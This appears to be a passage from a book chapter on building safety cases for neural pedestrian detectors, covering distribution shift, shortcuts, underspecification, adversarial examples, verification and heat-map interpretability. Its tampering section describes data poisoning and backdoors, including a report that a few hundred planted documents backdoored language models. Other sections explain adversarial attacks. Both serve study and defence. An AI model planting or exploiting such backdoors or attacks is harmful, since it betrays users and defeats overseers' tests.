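Even correctly labelled data covers only the places and times that the team recorded. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used and the data the model receives in use. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two causes. First, the world may change, as it did when electric scooters appeared. Many detection data sets contain no scooter riders, and a detector trained on them would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian, although scooter riders move much faster. Second, the team may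 have recorded its data with a different camera or image processing than the car uses, or in a different region.

Very small differences between datasets can reduce a model's accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period, and gave the paid workers who selected them the same instructions. The classifiers' accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images than on the original test set. The classifier that did best on the original set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

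Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Bad luck in drawing the images could account for only about one point. Developers might also have tuned their models to the old test set, which they had used for almost a decade. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. The results instead followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

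A model with 60% accuracy on the old images would lose nearly 14 points on the new ones, while a model with 80% would lose only about 11. The models' ranking also barely changed. That left the third explanation, that the new images were slightly harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains how this could have happened. Recht and colleagues had matched the difficulty of the two sets using the share of workers who accepted each image's label, asking about ten workers per image. An image whose label 70% of people would accept gets at least nine votes out of ten about 15% of the time. The pool of new photographs contained many such doubtful images, and those that scored high by chance entered the test set as easy images. The original images had already been through a selection, so fewer of their high scores were due to chance.

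Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each image and found an average acceptance of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The correction makes the classifiers look better, but it is not very reassuring for a safety case. Recht and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of the images, measured it, and found a good match. A team that collects data in a second city, intending it to resemble the data from the first, could be wrong by as much and not know it. The classifiers in this experiment are old, but newer kinds of model also lose accuracy under shift, including the tabular foundation models that Loza and colleagues tested.

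Developers often respond with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images with the same labels. A program can make a street darker, blur it or draw rain over it, so that the detector learns to find the same people in those conditions. This helps with changes that a program can imitate, but it would not have added electric scooters to the training data before they existed. Abrecht and colleagues add that augmentation can itself cause a mismatch if the altered images do not resemble the ones the car will record. They suggest that a careful mix of cameras and mounting positions can serve as natural augmentation. After release, the team has to keep collecting data, and the car needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

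### Shortcuts

A detector can also learn to rely on patterns that exist only because of how people collected the data, since training reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels. Researchers call this shortcut learning. For example, if most pedestrians in a training set are on marked crossings, the painted stripes are useful evidence of a pedestrian. A network that relies on them will do well on test images from the same collection, but may do much worse at detecting someone who crosses elsewhere.

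Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied it in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

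The hospitals had very different patients. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of about 0.86. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. If one patient with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, 73% of the time the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH, so the ranking is correct. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half.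 Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set.

The network could have used this rule, since a network trained in a separate experiment to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The network that scored 0.931 on the pooled images also did worse when tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

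To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about equally well on test images from those hospitals and on Indiana's. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, performance improved on the two hospitals' pooled test images but not on Indiana's. This result supports the explanation much more strongly than the original drop did, because few other differences between the training sets could account for the result.

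The study had only 39 pneumonia cases from Indiana, so the 0.815 could plausibly be anything from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at a single hospital showed no significant drop at Indiana, but with so few cases the study could have missed a moderate one. Programs labelled the NIH and Mount Sinai images by reading the doctors' reports, and they may have made different mistakes at each hospital.

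The experiment suggests two remedies. The team can balance the data so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease, and it can audit the results by subgroup, which here would have exposed the gap between 0.931 and 0.733. Both work only if someone has recorded the right attribute. Zech and colleagues found that a network could also tell which department of Mount Sinai had taken an X-ray, so even with the hospitals balanced, it might still predict disease from whether the X-ray came from the emergency department. For a pedestrian detector, the team can compare results for people on and off marked crossings only if it has labelled the crossings.

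### Equal scores, different behaviour

The hospital shortcut improved the test score, so any effective training procedure was likely to find it. In other cases, several patterns fit the data equally well. If every pedestrian in the data has both a visible head and visible legs, a detector can rely on either. A detector that relied on heads and one that relied on legs would have the same test score, but they would behave differently when a parked car hid someone's legs.

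D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. They then tested the copies on images with heavy artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. They repeated the experiment with 30 versions of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection. All 30 started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the final stage of training.

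The figures below are average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

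Average accuracy fell because of distribution shift, while the spread between copies is a result of underspecification. The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracies varied about twenty times as much on coarsely pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images also gave little indication of which copies would be most accurate on damaged images, so the usual test set could not have reliably identified the most robust copy.

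Even when the averages are close, the copies can make different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs in the categories that ObjectNet also covers, and on 50.9% of ObjectNet images.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease. They compared ten versions, which again differed only in the random start of their final training. The versions performed similarly on images from the types of camera they had trained on. Their performance varied more on a fifth type of camera, by more than the smaller number of images would explain. The skin classifier's accuracy on type IV skin varied more between versions than chance would suggest, though D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

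A safety case therefore cannot assume that evidence about a training procedure covers every network the procedure produces. If a team retrains its detector with a new seed, the new detector has new, untested behaviours, even if its score is identical to two decimal places. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviours the application needs, such as finding people whose legs are hidden. A team can train several versions and keep the one that does best on these tests, but it then needs fresh images for the final measurement to avoid leakage from choosing on a test set. Stress tests also cover only the conditions the team has thought of.

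### What very large pretrained models change

A model trained on far more images should have fewer gaps, and BiT's averages support this. BiT did better than ResNet-50 in every row of the table, by 35 points or more on three of the four kinds of damage. It is also a bigger network, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from the effect of the data.

The copies still differed from one another. Their spread was smaller than ResNet-50's on coarse pixels but more than twice as large on altered contrast and on ObjectNet. These figures may understate the problem, because all 30 copies shared one pretrained network and the figures therefore exclude any variation that arises in pretraining. For text, D'Amour and colleagues varied both stages, pretraining the language model BERT five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. On a task that scores how similar two sentences are, all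 the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, but they differed considerably in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women and men do.

These experiments date from 2020, and BERT's 340 million parameters are few by current standards. More recently, *Beyond IID* reported a broadly similar result for tabular data. The pretrained models of the time lost their lead when the test rows came from a source that was absent from training. Broad pretraining seems likely to raise a pedestrian detector's accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, perhaps by a lot. There is much less support for assuming that a pretrained detector's good score in the tested conditions is enough to establish how it will behave in others.

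### Tampering

Collecting data on a very large scale also gives outsiders a chance to tamper with it. In data poisoning, an attacker places examples in a training set to change what the model learns. The change can be a general loss of accuracy, which ordinary tests would probably catch. It can also be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Like two of D'Amour and colleagues' copies, a model with a backdoor and a clean one can have the same test score, but here an attacker has chosen the condition in which they differ.

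A few bad examples can affect a language model even when its training set is huge. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a few hundred planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor. In their experiments, the number needed hardly changed between small models and models some twenty times larger, which had trained on far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce meaningless text, and the researchers left open whether the result extends to more harmful behaviour or to the largest models.

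A team that records its own street scenes is less exposed to tampering with its training data than a developer who gathers text from the open internet. Tampering could still come through the contractors who label the images, any public images the team adds, or the pretrained network it starts from. The team can record where each image came from, restrict who may change the labels, and have a second group label a random sample. These measures do not cover the data used to train the pretrained network, and the team cannot assume that further training on clean images will remove a backdoor. Testing the finished detector is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless the test images happen to contain its trigger.

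## Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Even without a backdoor planted in its training data, a network can change its answer when its input changes slightly. Abrecht and colleagues call this brittleness, meaning that a change that leaves a scene's content intact can greatly change the prediction. In one of their examples, the network detects a person in a picture of a monkey after a guitar is pasted over part of the picture.

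Three kinds of brittleness matter for a pedestrian detector. Noise, blur and fog can make it miss people. Its detections can flicker between video frames that look the same. An adversary can also search for a small change to the input that makes it fail. A safety case needs separate evidence for each, because training that helps with one can make another worse. Larger changes, such as moving to a new city, are distribution shift.

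### Noise, blur and fog

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test for ordinary disturbances. It contains the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each damaged in 15 ways at five strengths, for a total of 3.75 million test images. The kinds of damage include camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Developers are supposed to test models on these images without having trained them on the same kinds of damage.

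Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the network's error rate on damage of kind c at strength s, then

corruption error for c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The overall score is the average over the 15 kinds of damage, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores about 77. DINOv3, a vision model with about seven billion parameters that Meta released in August 2025, scores about 20. AlexNet gets nearly four in five of the damaged images wrong, so DINOv3's score of 20 corresponds to an error rate of roughly 16%, not far above its error rate of about 12% on undamaged images.

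That is a big improvement, but DINOv3 was trained on about 1.7 billion images, many of them probably foggy or blurred. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about disturbances that people seldom photograph, such as a lens half covered in road salt. The benchmark also tests classifiers, and detectors may behave differently. In 2019, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues applied the same 15 kinds of damage to object detection, and standard detectors kept only 30 to 60% of their original performance.

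Artificial damage is also simpler than real damage. The benchmark's fog is a pale texture that covers near and far objects alike, whereas real fog hides distant objects more. An object at distance d keeps about exp(−3d/V) of its contrast, where V is the visibility. If the visibility is 100 metres, a person 10 metres away keeps about 74% of their contrast and a person 30 metres away keeps about 41%. A detector could therefore do well in artificial fog and still miss people at the distance where the car has to start reacting.

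### Detections that flicker

Abrecht and colleagues describe a detector that finds an object in some frames of a short video but not others, or whose confidence in it varies a lot, although the image hardly changes. Part of the cause is that detectors usually discard boxes below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the detector's confidence in a person goes from 0.52 to 0.49 and back to 0.53, the person goes undetected for one frame. Lowering the threshold would keep this person but let in more false detections.

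Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues measured this sensitivity in 2019 with 3,139 sets of neighbouring video frames that people had judged to look similar. A classifier got credit for a set only if it was right on every frame. Compared with scoring a single frame from each set, this lowered median accuracy by 16 percentage points on one of their two collections and by 10 on the other. For three object detectors, the median drop in mean average precision was 14 points. Testing on separate photographs would not have revealed this weakness.

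Counting how often a detection appears or disappears is not enough to judge the danger, because a detector that never finds the person doesn't flicker at all. Suppose two detectors each find a person in 15 of 20 frames. One misses every fourth frame, and the other misses five frames in a row. The code that requires three detections in five frames always accepts the person with the first detector, even though it flickers more, but loses the person for about half a second with the second.

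Flickering can still cause harm later in the system. Abrecht and colleagues note that it is a challenge for the components that receive the detections, such as a tracker, which links detections over time to estimate where someone is going. Uber's software in Tempe failed badly in this way, discarding the woman's earlier positions each time its classification of her changed.

### Changes chosen by an adversary

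In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make image classifiers fail by changing images too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Finding one takes a deliberate search, because random changes of the same size seldom have the same effect.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published in 2014. Consider a linear model with n inputs and the score w·x. An adversary who knows the weights can lower every input that has a positive weight by ε and raise every input that has a negative weight by ε. If m is the average size of a weight, the score falls by

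ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε · n · m

With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 to each input, the score falls by 1.0. If 0 is black and 1 is white, each change is about 2.5 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. If the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability of "pedestrian" drops from 62% to 38%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the score by about ε · m · √n, which is 0.01 here, a hundred times less. So a detector that passes a test with random noise may still be easy to attack.

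Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen. Backpropagation can compute the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels, and these slopes take the place of the weights. In their best-known example, a network recognised a panda with 58% confidence, but after an invisible change to the picture it labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

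Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected in 2016 that extra inputs also make ordinary scores larger, so a shift of 1.0 may not be enough to cross from one class to the other. The linear argument still explains why a directed change has much more effect than a random one, but not why training gives weight to patterns that people can't see.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a reason for that in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change to the image can reverse. Training reinforces these patterns, as it does shortcuts, whether or not people notice them. An adversary then only has to alter these patterns to change the model's prediction.

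Their main experiment had three steps:

1. They slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a trained network assigned it to another class, picked at random.
2. They relabelled each image with that class. To a person, most of the new labels were simply wrong, for instance a dog with the label "cat".
3. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

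The new network classified about 63% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images. In a reply the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples without such patterns, so fragile features can't explain all adversarial examples.

The two accounts are compatible. Many small changes add up, and some of them act on patterns that do help predict the labels. If Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, collecting more data of the same kind will not solve the problem, because the fragile patterns would predict the labels in the new data too.

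An attacker at the roadside can change the objects a camera films, though not its pixels. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues reported in 2018 that stickers on a stop sign made classifiers mistake it for another sign, including in video from a moving car. Abrecht and colleagues treat such a patch as what ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, which may lead the car not to stop. One possible safeguard they name is sensor fusion, which combines the detector's output with data from other sensors.

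### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training is the main way to make a network itself more resistant. Instead of the average loss on the training images, it minimises the average of the worst loss that an adversary could cause near each image:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the change to image i, and the condition limits the change in each value to at most ε. This condition is the threat model, which defines what the adversary is allowed to do. Computing the inner maximum exactly is too hard for a large network, so the training program approximates it by moving the image a few steps in the direction that increases the loss, returning it to the permitted range whenever a step goes too far. The program then updates the parameters on the altered image. With ten such steps per image, training takes about eleven times as much computation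 as ordinary training.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who popularised this formulation in 2017, found that adversarial training reduced a network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%, but the network still classified 45.8% of images correctly under a strong attack that could change each value by up to 8 grey levels. The theory of fragile features predicts some loss of ordinary accuracy, because the network has to stop using patterns that do predict the label.

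Testing a network with attacks can overstate its robustness, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences, seven of which relied on making the slopes useless to an attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore tests every entry with the same set of strong attacks. In late 2024, its best entries classified about 74 to 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker could change each value by up to 8 grey levels, compared with about 99% for ordinary networks on unaltered images.

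Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy in 2024. They estimated from the trend that more data and larger networks would raise it to a limit of about 90%. People also seem to reach only about 90% on such images, because some of the alterations change what the picture shows.

Abrecht and colleagues warn that adversarial training can also reduce robustness to some ordinary disturbances. Dong Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that such training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but lowered it on images with fog or altered contrast. A team that uses adversarial training for a pedestrian detector should therefore repeat its tests in bad weather, because the training may protect against rare attacks but make the detector less accurate in fog, which is more common.

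### Proof by bounding each layer

Formal verification can rule out every attack within a stated range, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can produce, up to the output.

The tiny network from the worked training example shows how this works. With its starting weights, the hidden units compute 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ and −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the score is the first minus the second. At the input (1, 2) the score is 0.5, and any positive score means "pedestrian". Suppose each input may change by up to 0.1:

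1. The first hidden unit stays between 0.925 and 1.075.
2. The second stays between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. The score is therefore at least 0.925 − 0.6 = 0.325, so the answer stays "pedestrian" for every permitted input.

If each input may change by up to 0.3, the same method gives a lowest score of 0.775 − 0.8 = −0.025, so the proof fails even though the property is still true. The method combined the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, but no single input produces both. A better verifier tracks how each unit depends on the inputs, and shows that the score is x₁ − 0.25x₂ throughout this range and never falls below 0.125.

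ReLU complicates this when a unit could be active or inactive within the range. The verifier can enclose the bend in the ReLU between two straight lines, which gives safe but looser bounds. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is active and one where it is not, and bounds each separately. With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ cases, so a verifier may run out of time without finding a proof or a counterexample.

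An annual competition compares the tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds of this kind with case splitting on graphics processors. It had also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. Its results from 2025 show how much depends on the network and the property:

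| Task | Parameters per network | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier for small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
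| Simplified object detector | not comparable | 61 | 0 | 11 |

At 138 million parameters, VGG16 was also the largest network in the 2026 competition. That figure is easy to overrate, because some of VGG16's 18 properties allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to the whole image. The percentages in the other rows are not general success rates either. For the transformers, for example, the task's organisers had removed images that were easy to prove or attack.

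The simplified detector is the closest to a pedestrian detector. The property to be verified is that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. But the detector's images measure only 52 by 52 pixels, about 1/740 of the pixels in a two-megapixel image. Its developers had also replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one and used adversarial training. Neither change was made to the traffic sign classifiers. Two of the three scored above 95% on ordinary German road signs, yet α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for nearly every property.

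A safety case that relies on a proof also relies on the program that produced it. One task in the 2025 competition consisted of 50 properties known to be false. Two tools reported proofs for some of them, one for 12 and the other for 18. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second in 2026. A safety assessor would still want independent evidence that its proofs are correct. A longer-term goal, according to Kaulen and colleagues, is to require tools to produce proofs for the properties they report as verified.

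Rounding is another problem. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one kind of hardware but not on another. Converting a network to 8-bit numbers changes it far more than this rounding does, so a team would have to verify the converted version.

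### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers that analyse a network layer by layer scale poorly to large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter avoided this problem in 2019 with randomised smoothing, which uses only the network's outputs. They make many copies of an image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value in each copy, classify the copies, and take the most common answer.

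Suppose the network gives the answer "pedestrian" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. If an adversary changes the image by a total distance d, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the share cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that the noisy copies of the altered image largely overlap with those of the original. This share stays above one half as long as d is smaller than the radius

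R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the adversary spreads the change evenly over all of them, the guarantee covers a change to each of up to 0.58 / √150,528, which is about 0.0015, or less than half a grey level. If the adversary changes only one value, the guarantee covers a change of up to about 148 grey levels. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values, and the guarantee covers an even change of only about 1.7 grey levels to each, far less than a sticker would cause.

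The guarantee applies to the majority answer, not to the network's answer on the original image. The network also has to classify very noisy copies, since σ = 0.25 corresponds to noise of 64 grey levels. And p has to be estimated from samples, so the result holds only with a stated confidence. Using 100,000 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet test images. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by first removing much of the noise with a separate model. A car could use fewer copies, but even 100 per frame at ten frames per second would mean running the network 1,000 times a second.

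### What a local certificate supports

A robustness certificate from either method is a guarantee about inputs close to one particular input. When a camera stores brightness in whole grey levels, rounding typically shifts a 224 by 224 image by a total distance of about 0.44, which is within the certified radius of 0.58. The certificate therefore supports the claim that such rounding won't change the answer on this image.

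Even a thin fog that changes every value by 10 grey levels shifts the image by a distance of about 15, or 26 times the radius. The classifier may still recognise the person, but the certificate provides no evidence that it will. Ordinary movement can also exceed the certified range. One task in the verification competition certifies image classifiers against camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 10 metres per second covers in a microsecond.

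Certificates are even less able to cover a new kind of vehicle. Each one applies only to images close to an existing image, so if no test image shows an electric scooter, no certificate covers anything like one. A certificate also doesn't show that the original answer was right. If the detector misses a person in a dark coat, a large radius proves only that it will also miss them in every image within that radius.

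In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) therefore use such evidence to support low-level claims, such as a network's robustness around a given input, but say it cannot justify the safety of a whole system by itself. In their framework, it contributes to initial confidence in the network, which operational data must then confirm.

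Verification can support broader claims when the inputs have a clear meaning. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition receive five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can define a range of encounters in advance and cover it with a single property. For a pedestrian detector, they would have to describe every image that shows a person in the car's path, a specification they lacked when they turned to machine learning.

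## Why a network's inner workings are hard to use as evidence

Since engineers can't prove that a pedestrian detector finds everyone in the car's path, they might look inside the network to check that it uses relevant features to detect people. If they could show that it responds to the shape of a body and ignores the stripes of a crossing, they would have reason to expect it to work well on streets they had not tested.

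Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat every calculation behind a given output. But the weights don't come with a description of what they do, for example that certain weights respond to legs and that the detector reports a person when it finds legs below a torso. Without such a description, an engineer cannot judge whether the calculation was sensible.

Abrecht and colleagues trace this opacity to two main sources. Training replaces hand-designed feature extractors with learned ones that are mostly counterintuitive, and the many units and nonlinear steps make it hard to follow how those features lead to an output. The individual values in an image are also hard to interpret. For the slippery-road warning, a reviewer could say whether a higher air temperature should raise or lower the score, but they couldn't do this for the 400,000th value in a camera image, because it may belong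 to a coat in one frame and to the road in the next.

A model with either meaningless inputs or many interactions, but not both, would be easier to review. A linear model on pixels has meaningless inputs, but each weight has the same effect in every image. A large decision tree on weather data has many interactions, but each split tests something a person can name. In a deep network, the effect of a weight depends on which other units are active, which in turn depends on millions of pixel values.

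### Safety activities that need a readable design

A code reviewer reading a braking calculation can notice that it fails when the closing speed is zero. The weights of a detector built on ResNet-50 can't be reviewed this way, because there are about 25 million of them and no document specifies what any of them should be. A checksum will reveal that file damage has flipped a weight's sign, but reading the weights will not reveal a bad value that training produced. Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, adds little because a single image runs nearly all of the network's code.

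The team also cannot trace the requirement "detect people in wheelchairs" to particular weights, or tell whether a unit that responds to some odd texture is needed to meet any requirement.

Fault-tree analysis starts from a hazard, such as the car not braking for a person, and works down through possible causes until it reaches events whose probability engineers can estimate. The tree might divide "the brakes do not respond" into a leaking line and a failed pump. Engineers can also list "dark clothing" and "low sun" under "the detector misses the person", but they can't show from the network's design that these are the causes or that the list is complete.

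Willers and colleagues say that opacity impedes methods such as fault-tree analysis and common-cause analysis. Common-cause analysis looks for single causes that defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose a car has a camera detector and a lidar detector, and each misses one person in 100. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss one person in 10,000. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, both miss at least one person in 1,000. Engineers checking two pumps would look for a shared power supply, but the shared cause in two networks might be that both rely on seeing legs, which no drawing of the system would show.

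Opacity also makes it hard to repair a known fault without side effects. A programmer who finds that hand-written code mishandles one case can often add a condition that applies only to that case. Suppose the tiny network from the worked training example still has its starting weights and misses a pedestrian at input (1, 5), where its score is −0.25. One training step on that example, again with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the score to 3.05 and corrects the miss. The same step raises the score at (0, 2) from −0.5 to 0.78. If the object at (0, 2) is a lamp post, the network correctly rejected it before the step but now classifies it as a pedestrian. The step changed all six weights, and four of them also affect the score for the lamp post. Developers can add the lamp post to the training data only if they discover the new error.

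These activities all look for the sources of errors, which a safety argument has to address. According to Abrecht and colleagues, evaluation without these activities consists mostly of statistical tests of a black box. Researchers have proposed several ways to examine a network's inner workings.

### Heat maps and their tests

A heat map colours an image according to how much each pixel mattered to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, here the slope of a class score S with respect to each input value:

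E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For the tiny network at (1, 2), the slopes are 1 and −0.25, so the map shows the first input as four times as influential as the second.

A slope describes only very small changes. It can be close to zero even for a feature the network relies on, if a fainter version of that feature would have produced the same confidence. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slopes along a straight path from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the actual image, and multiplying each average by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ. With a baseline of (0, 0), the tiny network's input (1, 2) gets attributions of 1 and −0.5, which add up to its score of 0.5.

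A heat map that highlights the outline of a pedestrian seems to show that the detector responded to the pedestrian. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend at all on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should differ in both comparisons.

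| Heat map | How it works | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the score for each pixel | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | slopes at the last convolutional layer, shown as a coarse map | map changes |
| Integrated gradients | average slope along a path, times the change in the pixel | outline of the object stays visible, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | slopes, with negative values set to zero on the way back | almost no change |

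Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture of a bird whether the network's weights were trained or random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces strikingly similar pictures without any training. A pedestrian has edges, so this kind of picture will outline the pedestrian whatever the network has learned.

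The weight-randomisation test also has weaknesses. Binder, Weber and colleagues show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because one noisy picture doesn't resemble another. They also argue that a faithful map can stay partly the same after randomisation. If the early layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, a faithful map will leave the grass dark even when the later layers are randomised. In their experiments, guided backpropagation predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image much better than the plain gradient did, although it had failed the randomisation test. They conclude that the test cannot rank heat-map methods.

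A team also cannot rely on somebody else's test of a method. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the weight-randomisation test to a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 images. After the classifier's last two blocks were given random weights, the maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues had seen SmoothGrad maps change substantially when they shuffled the labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for such methods, treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

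Some attribution methods also have a theoretical limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that they can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for example whether it relies on a spurious feature. The Bilodeau result applies to methods whose attributions add up to the change in the output, as those of integrated gradients do, and for which the attributions of a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. It covers model classes as flexible as neural networks, but does not show that the methods always fail. In practice, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) found in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that none of the methods they had analysed captured all the necessary information in every scenario, using artificial data built from logical rules, where the relevant inputs are known.

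Bilodeau and colleagues add that once the question is precise, running the model many times can work better. To find out whether a detector relies on crossing stripes, a team can erase the stripes from several hundred images, run the detector again and count the people it now misses. The team would still need a reason to suspect the stripes, and a heat map might provide one.

### Readable models instead of explained ones

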